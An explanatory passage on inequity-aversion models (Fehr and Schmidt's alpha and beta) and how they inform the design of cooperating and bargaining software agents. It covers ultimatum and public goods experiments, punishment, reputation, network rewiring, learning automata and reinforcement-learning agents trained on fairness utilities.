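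In these games, the model predicts that a player contributes only if her beta is at least 1 − a, where a is the amount in euros she gets back for each euro she pays in. Each euro she contributes costs her 1 − a and reduces her lead over every other player by 1 euro. In the earlier game with four players and a doubled pool, a is 0.5, so she needs a beta of at least 0.5. Even then, Fehr and Schmidt's results imply that one player with a lower beta is enough to end all contributions in equilibrium, because the others would fall behind him. Under the 1999 distribution, only 40% of people have a high enough beta, so all four players do in only 2.6% of random groups. The model can thus explain why cooperation collapses by the last rounds even though many people are willing to cooperate.

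Dannenberg and colleagues told participants what type of person their partner was. They found that people with a higher beta cooperated significantly more often, and that the pair's make-up affected its results. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2010), in *A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences*, had the same people play four games and found that the model predicted the overall pattern better than individual behaviour. They suggest that the model captures different motives in different games, and that these motives are only weakly correlated within a person. Dannenberg and colleagues think that the information about partners may explain the difference between the two studies. An agent in an open system usually lacks this information, so the less encouraging result of Blanco, Engelmann and Normann is the better guide for such systems.

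The contract experiments also suggest that averages are easier to predict than individuals. In one experiment, Fehr and Schmidt's two-type distribution predicted an average effort of 5.4, close to the observed 5.2, but an average bonus of 6.2, when employers actually paid 10.4. Under the model, each employer should pay either nothing or enough to equalise payoffs, but many paid something in between, and some paid a bonus in one round and none in another for the same effort.

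### Differences between populations and sums of money

Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran Ultimatum Games in 15 small-scale societies in the late 1990s. Average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga in Peru to 58% in the whaling village of Lamalera in Indonesia. The Machiguenga rarely refused low offers, while people in two groups in Papua New Guinea often refused offers of more than half. No beta below 1 can produce refusals of offers that high. De Jong and colleagues conclude that the usual averages are not universal, although purely selfish play is rare everywhere.

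The studies in Nunnari and Pozzi's analysis cover only 11 countries, mostly rich ones, but beta still varied, averaging 0.48 in southern Europe and 0.28 in both northern Europe and the United States. Dannenberg, Sturm and Vogt found few significant regional differences among their climate negotiators and took this as support for the idea that inequity aversion is "hard-wired". Their evidence is weak because excluding inconsistent answers changed the sample. Africans made up 31 of the 116 participants but only 9 of the 62 with usable alphas.

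The negotiators had an average alpha of 0.37 and an average beta of 0.59, compared with 0.09 and 0.36 for students who had faced the same kind of choices. Only 8% of the people invited took part, and those who care about equity may have been more willing to answer. Across all the studies in the meta-analysis, however, students did not differ significantly from other participants.

Responders' decisions also depend on the size of the sum, which the acceptance formula leaves out. Under the formula, a responder with an alpha of 0.6 refuses an offer of 20% whether the sum is 10 euros or 100,000. In 2011 Steffen Andersen and colleagues published an experiment in villages in north-east India with sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees, the largest worth months of wages. Earlier experiments with high stakes had produced few low offers, so the researchers told proposers how to earn more by offering less.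 As the sum rose, responders became less likely to refuse the same percentage, and at the highest stakes refusals almost disappeared.

A designer could let alpha fall as the sum grows. A program that instead used thresholds from 10-euro experiments to negotiate the sale of a house would overestimate how much the other side would give up to avoid an unequal deal.

### Standards that people learn

A fixed alpha also assumes that a person's idea of a fair offer stays the same. In 2013 Ting Xiang, Terry Lohrenz and Read Montague modelled this idea as an expectation that changes with experience. Their participants responded to a series of ultimatum offers, and some became used to high offers while others became used to low ones. The two groups then refused identical offers at different rates.

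In the model, the responder is a Bayesian observer who starts with a belief about typical offers and revises it after each one. The full version also tracks how much offers vary, but a simple version shows how the standard moves. If she initially expects m<sub>0</sub>, and this belief carries as much weight as k observed offers, then after n offers she expects

m = (k × m<sub>0</sub> + sum of the n offers)/(k + n)

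She then compares an offer x with m instead of with the proposer's payoff. If x is less than m, her utility is x − α(m − x). Suppose she expects 40 out of 100, k is 5 and α is 2. An offer of 25 has a utility of 25 − 30 = −5, so she refuses it. After ten offers of 20, she expects (200 + 200)/15 = 26.7. The same offer of 25 now has a utility of about 21.7, so she accepts it. Here α weights how far an offer falls below her expectation, so a designer can't take its value from the estimates above.

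People can also adopt someone else's fairness standard. In *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through vicarious learning*, Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues (2024) recruited 200 people in the US for a three-part experiment. Participants first responded to ultimatum offers ranging from 10 to 90 cents out of a dollar. They then accepted or refused offers on behalf of another person, called the Teacher, and learned after each decision what the Teacher would have preferred. Finally, they again responded to offers made to themselves.

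Half of the participants had a Teacher who objected only to getting less than the proposer, and the other half had one who also objected to getting more. The second group later refused 70-cent offers about 9 percentage points more often than before, and 90-cent offers about 12 points more often. They also rated these offers as less fair. In the first group, refusals of such offers did not change significantly. Refusals of low offers rose by 12 to 18 points in both groups.

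Zhang and colleagues compared two explanations of how participants learned what the Teacher wanted. In the first, a participant learns separately for each type of offer whether to accept it. In the second, the participant infers the Teacher's alpha and beta and uses them to predict every answer. The second fitted better. It also accounts for the result of a follow-up experiment in which participants received no feedback on the most unequal offers. Those whose Teacher had objected to receiving 70 cents became more likely to refuse 90 cents, both for the Teacher and for themselves.

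The Fehr and Schmidt function implies this generalisation. A responder refuses 70 out of 100 only if 70 − 40β is negative, which requires β above 1.75. She refuses 90 if β is above 1.125, so anyone who refuses 70 must also refuse 90. But Fehr and Schmidt kept β below 1, so a program limited to their range could never learn what this Teacher wants.

The editors of eLife, which published a later version as *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning*, called the evidence "incomplete". They were concerned that participants might not have learned egalitarianism, and that seeing a more selfish Teacher might instead have reduced the other group's guilt. Refusals rose within the first group, which suggests that this is not the whole explanation. The fairness ratings are more ambiguous, because the group with the more selfish Teacher came to rate advantageous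 offers as fairer. A third group with an indifferent Teacher, or none, would help separate the two effects.

### What an agent can learn about a stranger

One answer from a stranger gives only a limit on her alpha. Refusing 30 out of 100 means her alpha is above 0.75, and later accepting 40 means it is at most 2. An agent can combine such limits with a population distribution. Under the 1999 distribution, a refusal of 30 rules out the two lowest types and leaves a 75% chance that her alpha is 1 and a 25% chance that it is 4. The refusal raises the agent's best offer from 34 to 45, because offering 34 next would earn it 66 × 0.75 = 49.5 on average, while offering 45 would earn it a certain 55.

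Acceptance changes less than rejection does. If the responder accepts 34 euros, her alpha is 0, 0.5 or 1 with equal probability. The agent could test a lower offer of 26 next time, but she would accept it with a probability of only two thirds, so the agent would earn 49.3 euros on average instead of 66. If she accepts, the agent gains 8 euros in every later round. The test therefore costs 16.7 euros on average and brings in an average of 5.3 for each later round, so it pays only if at least four more rounds follow. Even this estimate is optimistic, because someone used to 34 may see 26 as a step down, and a responder who expects to meet the agent again may hold out for a better offer by refusing one she would otherwise accept.

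When the agent knows nothing about the stranger, overestimating alpha usually loses less money than underestimating it. Using the two averages from the meta-analysis, the agent would offer 17 euros with an alpha of 0.24 and 32 euros with an alpha of 0.83. If it offers 32 to someone who would have taken 17, it keeps 68 euros instead of 83, a loss of 15. If it offers 17 to someone who wanted 32, it loses all 68. The low offer is better only if the stranger's chance of accepting it is above 68/83, or 82%.

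Mistakes about beta matter when the agent decides whether to trust a stranger with a contribution. In the two-player Public Goods Game with a multiplier of 1.5, contributing alongside another contributor earns 5 euros, contributing alone loses 2.5, and staying out earns nothing. An agent that would contribute if it took part should therefore take part whenever the chance that the stranger contributes is above one third. An agent that assumes everyone is selfish avoids the 2.5 euro loss but never finds out who would have cooperated.

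## Responding to unfairness by refusing, punishing and leaving

In de Jong and Tuyls's template, an agent that contributes alongside a stranger and gets nothing in return can refuse a division, give up some of its own payoff to punish the other agent, or stay away in future. It takes one of these actions whenever doing so gives it a higher utility.

For an inequity-averse agent in a two-player game, the decision to punish comes down to one inequality. If an agent that is behind spends c to take e from the other player, the gap shrinks by e − c. As long as the agent is still behind afterwards, punishing raises its utility when

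α(e − c) > c

The left side is the value of narrowing the gap, and the right side is what the punisher gives up to narrow it. For the exploited contributor, alpha is 0.6, c is 1 and e is 3, so the left side is 1.2 and the right side is 1. She therefore gains 0.2, however large the gap is.

This holds only if the agent is still behind after punishing. If it is only 1 euro behind, the same punishment puts it 1 euro ahead. It gains 0.6 from no longer being behind, but it pays 1 euro and loses another 0.3 from being ahead, since beta is 0.3. With these parameters, it would not punish if the gap were smaller than about 1.78 euros.

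Refusing an offer in the Ultimatum Game is the same kind of punishment, in which the responder gives up her share so that the proposer loses his. If c is her share and e is his, the inequality gives the same acceptance threshold as before.

In a larger group, a punisher also falls behind the contributors who did not punish. Fehr and Schmidt show that a lone punisher in a group of n acts only if

c/e < α/[(n − 1)(1 + α)]

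With an alpha of 0.6, the limit is 0.375 for two players and 0.125 for four. Each euro she spends must therefore destroy more than 8 euros in a group of four, compared with 2.67 in a pair. If each euro destroys only 3, no alpha is high enough to make her punish alone in a group of four. She is more willing to punish if others do too, because she then doesn't fall behind them. Three punishers with an alpha of 1 and a beta of 0.6 would all punish even if each euro destroys only 3.

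The threat of punishment alone can be enough to make selfish players contribute. Fehr and Schmidt collected results from 1,042 participants in games without punishment, of whom 73% contributed nothing in the final round. In an experiment with punishment, about 80% contributed everything in the final round, although most of the same people had contributed almost nothing without it. A high alpha lowers contributions when there is no punishment, because people stop contributing to avoid falling behind the free riders, but raises them when there is, because it makes threats to punish credible.

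### Leaving the punishing to others

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, found that people punish free riders heavily even when they get no material benefit from it. This is puzzling because contributors who leave the punishing to others do better. In the game where four players start with 10 euros each and the pool is doubled, if three pay in, they finish with 15 euros each and the free rider with 25. If one contributor then spends 1 euro to take 3 from the free rider, she has 14 and the other two contributors still have 15. If the free rider pays in next time, all four get 20, so the two who didn't punish benefit as much as she does.

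Researchers call these two players second-order free riders because they pay into the pool but not towards punishing players who don't. In models where successful strategies spread, contributors who don't punish gradually replace those who do, and ordinary free riders then replace the contributors. Punishing those who fail to punish prevents this in simulations, but de Jong and colleagues report that researchers do not observe people doing this.

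It is also hard to see how punishment could begin, because a lone punisher among free riders would have to give up some of its own payoff to punish all of them. De Jong and colleagues, following Robert Boyd and Sarah Mathew, therefore say that a theory should explain both how punishment becomes established and how it survives.

Inequity aversion explains why people would punish, but not why they became inequity-averse. *An Evolutionary Model of Cooperation, Fairness and Altruistic Punishment* (Hetzer and Sornette, 2013) simulated Public Goods Games with punishment in which agents began with purely selfish preferences. An aversion to having less than others evolved, became dominant and remained stable.

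The designer of a software system can avoid part of the problem by programming her agents to punish. That part remains in an open system, where each owner could save money by turning off punishment in their own agents and relying on everyone else's to punish.

### Reputation

People who punish unfairness can recover what they lose by it if others hear about it. In 2000 Martin Nowak and colleagues studied a simplified Ultimatum Game with only a high and a low offer, such as 40 and 20. When proposers know nothing about responders, the simulated population ends up offering and accepting 20. When proposers can find out what a responder has accepted before, they offer 40 to someone known to refuse 20. A responder who refuses once loses 20, but she gets it back when the next proposer who has heard about it offers her 40 instead of 20.

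De Jong and colleagues report that reputation made a fair outcome possible in this model but did not guarantee it. The population settled on either high or low offers, depending on where it started. The same happened when proposers could offer any amount. Karl Sigmund and colleagues found in 2001 that reputation was much more effective when agents could punish those with a bad name than when they could reward those with a good one.

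A program needs a rule for tracking reputations. Under image scoring, an agent's score rises when it helps someone and falls when it passes up a chance to help, and agents help only those with a high enough score. But an agent that refuses to help a known free rider also lowers its own score. Under an alternative rule, good standing, every agent starts in good standing and loses it only by refusing to help another agent in good standing.

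Reputation systems can have free riders too, because someone has to watch and assess others. Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2016), in *Indirect reciprocity can overcome free-rider problems on costly moral assessment*, note that agents who avoid this work can easily destabilise cooperation. In their solution, the system checks beforehand who has contributed to the assessments and gives a bad image to those who haven't, so that other agents refuse to help them.

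### The option of staying out

Christoph Hauert and colleagues added a third choice to the Public Goods Game, staying out for a small fixed income. Suppose staying out earns 3 euros and each player gains 10 if all contribute. When most players free-ride, the pool is nearly empty, so staying out earns more. When most players stay out, a few contributors who play together can earn more than 3, so contributing spreads. Free riders then exploit the contributors, and the cycle starts again.

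The cycle keeps cooperation from disappearing but does not make it last. According to de Jong and colleagues, Boyd and Mathew showed in 2007 that punishers can invade the changing mix of strategies and then tend to persist, so the population cooperates most of the time. Hauert and colleagues found that in small populations where new strategies rarely appear, punishment became dominant if players could stay out, and free riding became dominant if they could not. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) concludes from this literature that the option to abstain helps costly punishment become established.

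These results show how punishment could begin, at least where agents can stay out of the interaction. Programs that have to share a single network connection may not have that choice. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* points out that contributors who do withdraw are safe from free riders but lose the benefits of cooperation, which punishment would let them keep.

### Punishing and rewiring in a network

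De Jong and Tuyls combined punishment with a limited form of leaving. Their agents form a network in which most have a few neighbours and a few have many. In each step, a randomly chosen agent plays a two-player Public Goods Game with a random neighbour. Each contributes any amount from 0 to 10, and the pool is multiplied by 1.5 and split equally.

The utility function is simply the agent's payoff minus its neighbour's:

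u<sub>i</sub> = r<sub>i</sub> − r<sub>j</sub>

Here r<sub>i</sub> and r<sub>j</sub> are the two players' payoffs. Both players receive the same amount from the pool, so the difference between their payoffs is the difference between their contributions. If an agent contributes 8 and its neighbour contributes 2, the agent loses 0.5 and the neighbour gains 5.5, so the agent's utility is −6.

Punishment takes e, which is 3, from the neighbour. De Jong and Tuyls (2009), in *Learning to Cooperate in a Continuous Tragedy of the Commons*, set the punisher's cost at 1 in an earlier version. At that price, punishing always raises this utility by 2, so any agent that is behind would want to punish. But the model makes it do so only with probability

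−u<sub>i</sub>/C

In the example the probability is 6/10, or 60%. If the neighbour had paid in 7, it would be 10%.

The 2011 paper explains why the agents should not always punish. They learn by trying contributions close to their current one and comparing the results. These are the average payoffs of an agent whose neighbour pays in 8:

| Contribution | Without punishment | If the neighbour always punishes a shortfall | If the probability matches the shortfall |
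|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.50 | 2.50 | 3.70 |
| 3 | 5.25 | 2.25 | 3.75 |
| 7 | 4.25 | 1.25 | 3.95 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

When punishment is certain, contributing 8 is still the best choice, but an agent that tries 3 instead of 2 loses another 0.25. It therefore learns to contribute less, and would discover the advantage of 8 only by making a large jump. When punishment is proportional, every small increase in contribution raises the agent's payoff.

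Withholding a single unit saves the agent 1 and reduces its share of the pool by 0.75, for a gain of 0.25. It also raises the chance of punishment by 10 percentage points, which adds an average loss of 0.3, so the agent ends up 0.05 worse off. In general, withholding leaves the agent worse off on average when e is greater than (1 − r/2) × C, which is 2.5 here. Proportional punishment also resembles human behaviour. Fehr and Gächter found that people punish free riders more the further their contributions fall below the group's standard.

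An agent that is behind can also cut its link to the neighbour, again with a probability equal to the shortfall divided by 10. It then links to a random neighbour of the agent it has left. De Jong and Tuyls did not let agents choose their new partners freely, because exploiters would have used this to find generous agents. An agent cannot cut a link if that would leave either agent with no links.

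Rewiring alone had led exploiters to cooperate in earlier simulations by Francisco Santos and colleagues, where agents copied successful neighbours. Exploiters ran out of partners, earned little, and imitated the cooperators. De Jong and Tuyls's agents learn only from their own payoffs, so an agent can't learn from losing a link that it contributed too little. Rewiring instead makes punishment more effective, because an exploiter loses most of its links and then plays mainly against well-connected cooperators that punish it.

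### What the simulations found

De Jong and Tuyls tested populations of 50, 100, 200 and 500 agents. One third of each population always contributed 10 and punished anyone who contributed less. Another third began by contributing nothing, and the rest began at around 7. These last two groups could change their contributions as they learned.

| | Without rewiring | With rewiring |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours with similar contributions | about 75% | nearly 100% |
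| Average contribution | about 9 | closer to 10 |
| Games per agent before contributions settled | about 5,500 | about 5,000 |

Population size made little difference. Agents rewired their connections after fewer than 1% of games, so a small amount of leaving had a large effect. Rewiring also concentrated the network, and in populations of 50, one agent could end up with more than 30 neighbours. This helps if that agent always contributes, but would be a weakness if it failed or came under new ownership.

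Neighbours can agree without cooperating. If all agents start by contributing nothing, none is behind, so none has a reason to punish and contributions stay at zero. De Jong and Tuyls therefore added agents that always contribute. Without them, the population settled at contributions of about 7, the most cooperative level present at the start. Without rewiring, the learners stayed near 7 until about 40% of the population always contributed 10. With rewiring, a small percentage of these agents was enough to bring everyone to full contributions.

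The punishment payoffs do not fully explain this rise. An agent that contributes more than its neighbour also gains 0.25 by withholding a unit, and it risks no punishment until it falls below the neighbour's level. On these payoffs alone, it has a stronger reason to cut back than its neighbour has to contribute more. The rise may therefore depend on details of the learning process, and a designer should check that it occurs in a new system before relying on it there.

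The simulations also leave out the second-order problem, in which an agent contributes but leaves the punishing to others. An agent built by an outsider might do this, but none of the simulated agents does. They learn how much to contribute, while a rule set by the designer fixes how often they punish. Nor do the simulations include an exploiter that never learns. Rewiring could isolate such an agent, but punishing it would waste money.

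Other models support the idea of adding a few agents with fixed behaviour. *Evolution of Collective Fairness in Hybrid Populations of Humans and Agents* (Santos, Pacheco and colleagues, 2019) studied an Ultimatum Game in which one proposer makes an offer to a group and a minimum number of members must accept it. In the online experiment, people offered more when the rule required more acceptances. In the model, a few agents programmed to make high offers and refuse low ones made fair behaviour more stable, even when the rule required few acceptances.

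The results can also be perverse. *Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents* (Cimpeanu and Stewart, 2023) simulated people who copy successful players and meet artificial agents in about a tenth of their encounters. These agents tend to refuse low offers, and they offer each person the least they estimate that person will accept. In some runs everyone became fair, and in others everyone remained selfish. In a third outcome, people made fair offers that the artificial agents accepted, but refused every offer from one another. Demanding more had brought people better offers from the artificial agents, so their demands rose above what other people offered. This outcome disappeared when the artificial agents were set to accept nothing less than an even split.

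### Retaliation, mistakes and waste

The punishment condition assumes that the other player does not retaliate. The exploited contributor gains 0.2 by punishing if the free rider does nothing in response. If the free rider then spends 1 euro to take 3 from her, she loses 4.2, so a 5% chance of retaliation is enough to make punishing a bad choice.

People also punish those who contribute more than they do, which inequity aversion cannot explain. An agent that is ahead because it contributed less would reduce its own payoff by punishing and widen a gap it dislikes. Benedikt Herrmann and colleagues found in 2008 that this antisocial punishment varies across societies. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) interprets it as retaliation and notes that it cancels the disciplinary effect of punishment. In an open system that lets every agent punish any other, exploiters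 can also punish the agents they exploit.

Errors matter in de Jong and Tuyls's model because the expected punishment for withholding a unit is only slightly larger than the gain. An agent that withholds a unit gains 0.25 and loses an expected 0.3. If agents miss more than one sixth of shortfalls, the expected loss drops below 0.25 and withholding becomes profitable again. A designer could raise the punishment, e, from 3 to 6, which would keep it effective until agents missed more than 58% of shortfalls. But an agent punished by mistake would then lose 6, more than the 5 it gains when both players contribute fully.

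Even accurate punishment can cost more than it achieves. Suppose the exploited contributor can buy as much punishment as she likes at the same price. Each euro she spends on it still raises her utility by 0.2, so she spends 5 to take 15. Both players end up 7.5 euros down, and together they have 20 euros less than before the punishment. In experiments, Alsobay and colleagues found that punishment consistently raised contributions, but its effect on participants' earnings ranged from a 43% improvement to a 44% reduction. The effect depended on combinations of features. For example, making games longer improved the results of punishment by an amount that depended on whether players could communicate. A designer should therefore measure both the group's contributions and its earnings after the cost of punishment.

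### How people treat artificial agents

People may respond differently when the agent that treats them unfairly is a machine. In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) had nearly 2,000 people play Public Goods Games in groups of four for 20 rounds. Everyone played with people, but the researchers told some participants that their partners were machines, so any difference in cooperation must have come from participants' beliefs about their partners.

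Participants contributed less when they believed their partners were machines rather than humans. The option to punish raised contributions in both cases but left a gap of 1.0 to 4.2 tokens. The option to reward did not close the gap on its own either. The gap disappeared only when participants could both punish and reward, a result Makovi and colleagues had not predicted. Their exploratory explanation is that the risk of punishment may have stopped participants from testing whether machines would reward smaller contributions.

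Participants used about 2% of their opportunities to punish when they thought their partners were people and about 4% when they thought their partners were machines. These rates are too low to show that people punish machines more readily, but they show that the possibility of punishment can raise contributions even if players seldom use it.

Studies disagree on whether people blame machines less than humans. Zhang (2024) gave 499 people an unfair allocation from either an AI or a person. In a later game, 11.7% of those the AI had treated unfairly gave up money to punish an unfair player, compared with 18.7% of those a person had treated unfairly. Further experiments suggested that people blamed the AI less. But in *Who's to Blame*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) found that blame depended on whether an agent had violated a norm, not on whether it was human. The results may differ because Meier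 and colleagues studied machines that people perceived as autonomous, and people may blame a machine less when they see it as following instructions.

Punishing a machine may also be less satisfying. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm*, Eng and Yam found that people considered machines capable of wrongdoing and punished them for it, but felt a weaker sense of justice afterwards than when they punished people. If people punish partly for that feeling, an alpha estimated from games between humans could overstate how much they would pay to punish a program.

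*Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior* (2025) reports that participants punished selfish decision makers equally whether they had followed an AI's advice or a human's, but held those who followed the AI's advice more responsible.

People seem willing to let language models refuse offers for them. Niszczota and Antoniou found that participants considered it no less appropriate for a language model to reject an offer on someone's behalf than for a person to do so. But there is little evidence that language models punish as people do. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players*, adding punishment to a Public Goods Game raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens, but language-model agents' final contributions fell slightly. The agents also showed no sign of retaliating.

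*Outraged AI* (2025) tested four older language models as outsiders who could pay to punish an unfair division. The models punished more often than people did, and the cost affected their decisions less. Their punishment jumped when the division changed from 15/15 to 16/14 and stayed high as it became more unequal, while people's punishment increased more gradually. An agent that learns in small steps would have trouble learning from such punishers, because moving from a 20/10 split to 17/13 would cost it 3 without making punishment much less likely.

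## Training agents on a fairness utility

In de Jong and Tuyls's network, agents learned from their payoffs, so unfairness affected their learning only when a neighbour punished it. A designer can also give the learning algorithm a fairness utility, so that an unequal result counts as worse even if nobody punishes it. De Jong and colleagues give two reasons for building fairness into agents: people expect it of agents that work with them, and fair agents can get better results than selfish ones. Later researchers have mostly aimed for better results, using formulas from studies of people. The two aims need different evidence, since agents that collect more apples as a group may still divide them in a way people would call unfair.

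### A learner that tries two demands

In their 2008 experiments, de Jong and colleagues used continuous action learning automata, simple algorithms that choose an amount from a continuous range. Each automaton stores a bell curve over possible demands, with a mean μ and a spread σ (its standard deviation). In every round it tries two demands, the mean itself and a random draw x from the curve. If f is the feedback on a demand, the updates are:

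μ ← μ + λ × (f(x) − f(μ))/σ × (x − μ)/σ

σ ← σ + λ × (f(x) − f(μ))/σ × [((x − μ)/σ)² − 1] − λK(σ − σ<sub>min</sub>)

Here λ = 0.05 is the learning rate, and K = 0.1 controls how fast the spread shrinks. A tiny minimum, σ<sub>min</sub>, keeps the spread from reaching zero.

The first formula moves the mean towards x if x did better than the mean, and away from x if it did worse. The second widens the spread when a demand far from the mean does well or a nearby one does badly, because both suggest that the best demand lies further away. Its last term gradually narrows the spread so that the automaton converges.

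Suppose a proposer with a beta of 0.3 is dividing 100 euros. Its mean demand is 60, with a spread of 5, and it tries 65. If the responder accepts both demands, the proposer's utility is 54 at 60 and 56 at 65, so the mean rises by 0.05 × 2/5 × 5/5 = 0.02. Trying 55 would have given a utility of 52 and also raised the mean by 0.02. At this rate, the proposer needs about 1,100 rounds to get from an even split to the most that a responder with an alpha of 0.6 will let it keep.

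### Why inequity aversion breaks the learner

The proof that these automata find a (local) optimum assumes that feedback changes smoothly, which it doesn't in the Ultimatum Game. The proposer's utility rises steadily to 59.1 at a demand of 72.7 euros. If the proposer demands slightly more, the responder refuses and the proposer's utility drops to zero.

By the time the proposer reaches this edge, its spread may be only 0.02. If its mean is 72.72 and it tries 72.74, the demand at the mean earns 59.1 and the higher one earns nothing. The formula divides this difference by the spread and lowers the mean by 0.05 × 59.1/0.02, or about 148 euros, to minus 75 euros. A narrower spread causes a bigger jump, and de Jong and colleagues saw means of around minus a million.

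The opposite problem arises when both agents demand too much, because both earn zero and the mean doesn't move. De Jong and colleagues write that the spread doesn't change either, but by their formula it keeps shrinking, which makes the agents even less likely to escape.

The first of their two repairs limits f(x) − f(μ) to the range from −σ to σ. In the example, this reduces the fall in the mean from 148 euros to 0.05. The limit has little effect for demands between 50 and 72.7, because utility rises by only 0.4 per euro there and the difference exceeds σ in about 1% of trials.

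The second repair applies when both demands earn zero. It replaces f(x) with μ − x when μ − x is positive, so a draw below the mean counts as an improvement and pulls the mean down. This assumes that an agent whose demand fails should ask for less, which is reasonable for a greedy proposer but wrong for an agent whose own share was too small. De Jong and colleagues report that if agents start from a division that one of them rejects, the original rule leaves them there and the repaired rule teaches them all to demand nothing. Their agents therefore have to start from a division that everyone accepts.

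### Results from 2 to 100 agents

In the main experiments, agents started from an equal split and learned for 10,000 rounds, with an alpha of 0.6 and a beta of 0.3. De Jong and colleagues ran most games 1,000 times and counted a run as successful if the agents found an acceptable division and kept to it.

| Game | Learning rule | Prediction | Average result | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
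| Ultimatum Game, 2 players | Original | 72.7 and 27.3 | 72.3 and 27.7 | 100% |
| Nash Bargaining Game, 2 players | Original | At least 27.3 each | 46.5 and 46.6 | 0% |
| Nash Bargaining Game, 2 players | Repaired | At least 27.3 each | 48.2 and 48.2 | 100% |
| Ultimatum Game, 3 players | Repaired | At least 15.8 each | 41, 41 and 18 | 100% |

The original rule worked in the two-player Ultimatum Game, perhaps because only the proposer was learning and the responder followed a fixed rule. In the Nash Bargaining Game, both players experiment at once. They also start with claims that add up to exactly 100, so if one raises its claim and the other doesn't lower its own, both get nothing.

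In the three-player game, the first player could have taken about 64 without a refusal, but took only 41. De Jong and colleagues consider this human-like, since few people exploit the others in such games. But the first player took less because the second was raising its demand at the same time, and the third reached its limit before either could get far ahead.

With 100 agents, an equal share is 1 euro, and learning steps that suit shares of 50 euros are too large. Even with the repaired rule, the agents kept to an acceptable division in only 81% of runs of the Ultimatum Game and about half of the runs of the Nash Bargaining Game. When de Jong and colleagues cut the learning rate and the minimum spread by a factor of ten, the agents kept to an acceptable division in every run.

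These results show that the automata can learn the strategies implied by the utility function. They are weaker evidence that the agents behave as people do, because de Jong and colleagues compared the agents with the model's predictions and earlier findings, without testing new participants. The proposer learned to offer 27.7 euros, roughly the least that this responder will accept, whereas human proposers offer about 40% on average.

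Fair offers can also emerge from ordinary reinforcement learning. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes Ultimatum Games between agents that use Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action. The agents generally reached a high level of fairness when they gave weight to past experience and future rewards. We therefore can't tell from an agent's offers alone whether it has a preference for fairness.

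### Fairness in games that unfold over time

A bargaining automaton chooses one number per round, whereas a deep reinforcement learning agent uses a neural network to choose an action based on its current observation. Training adjusts the network to increase the agent's total reward over many steps. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) added the Fehr and Schmidt function to such agents.

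They first had to deal with timing. If one agent eats an apple now and another eats one a moment later, a comparison of their rewards at each step would find inequality twice, though they end up equal. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running scores that fade over time:

e<sub>i</sub>(t) = d × e<sub>i</sub>(t − 1) + r<sub>i</sub>(t)

u<sub>i</sub>(t) = r<sub>i</sub>(t) − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(e<sub>j</sub>(t) − e<sub>i</sub>(t), 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(e<sub>i</sub>(t) − e<sub>j</sub>(t), 0)

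Here r is the reward at step t, e is the running score, and d is the fraction of the score that carries over to the next step. If d is 0.9, an apple eaten ten steps ago counts as 0.35 of an apple. Every agent can see everyone's running score.

The agent is penalised for a gap at every step until the gap fades, so the total penalty depends on d as well as on alpha and beta. With a d of 0.9, the penalty for a lead of one apple over everybody adds up to 10β. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with a beta of 0.05 and an alpha of 5. With these values, the total penalty is half an apple for that lead and 12.5 apples for being one apple behind just one of four others.

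A beta of 0.05 would have little effect in a single round. For the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) gives a threshold for beta of (T − R)/(T − S), where R is the payoff from mutual cooperation, T the payoff from exploiting a cooperator, and S the payoff from being exploited. With R = 3, T = 5 and S = 1, beta must exceed 0.5 before a player prefers cooperating with a cooperator to exploiting one. A designer therefore can't use values measured in one-shot experiments in the time-smoothed formula.

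Hughes and colleagues tested groups of five agents in two games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone clears waste from the water supply, which earns the cleaner nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more uneaten apples are nearby, and a patch that agents strip bare never recovers. Each apple gives a reward of 1 in both games. Any agent can also fine another, which takes 1 from its own reward and 50 from the target's.

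| | Aversion to being ahead (beta) | Aversion to being behind (alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | Large improvement, with two of the five agents cleaning consistently | No improvement |
| Harvest | Small improvement | Larger improvement, even with only one averse agent |

In Cleanup, agents that disliked being ahead soon learned to clean, because others ate the apples that grew as a result. This worked only if most of the group had the aversion, since others could exploit the agents that did. In Harvest, agents that disliked being behind fined those who ate too much, who then learned to eat less, but the fines destroyed a large part of the group's return.

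Inequity aversion can raise a group's return because the penalty for inequality comes early. Agents have difficulty learning that eating an apple now contributes to a shortage much later, and the penalty gives them an earlier signal. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty, the benefit disappeared. However, an immediate penalty unrelated to fairness might work as well.

### What later experiments changed

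Other researchers have had much less success with the same formula. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, trained pairs of agents in a version of Cleanup where half of all attempts to clean failed. Both agents learned to clean in only 2 of 10 runs with inequity aversion. They did so in 9 of 10 runs with a utility that combined altruism and fairness:

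u = (w × R<sub>self</sub><sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − w) × R<sub>other</sub><sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>

Each R is the sum of an agent's future rewards, w is the weight the agent puts on its own rewards, and a lower ρ means a stronger preference for equality. In Cleanup, Wei and colleagues set w to 0.3 and ρ to 0.2. With these values, 8 apples for each agent are worth 8 to the agent, while 16 for itself and none for the other are worth 0.04. In Harvest, inequity-averse pairs earned less than selfish pairs, though that comparison used a single random seed.

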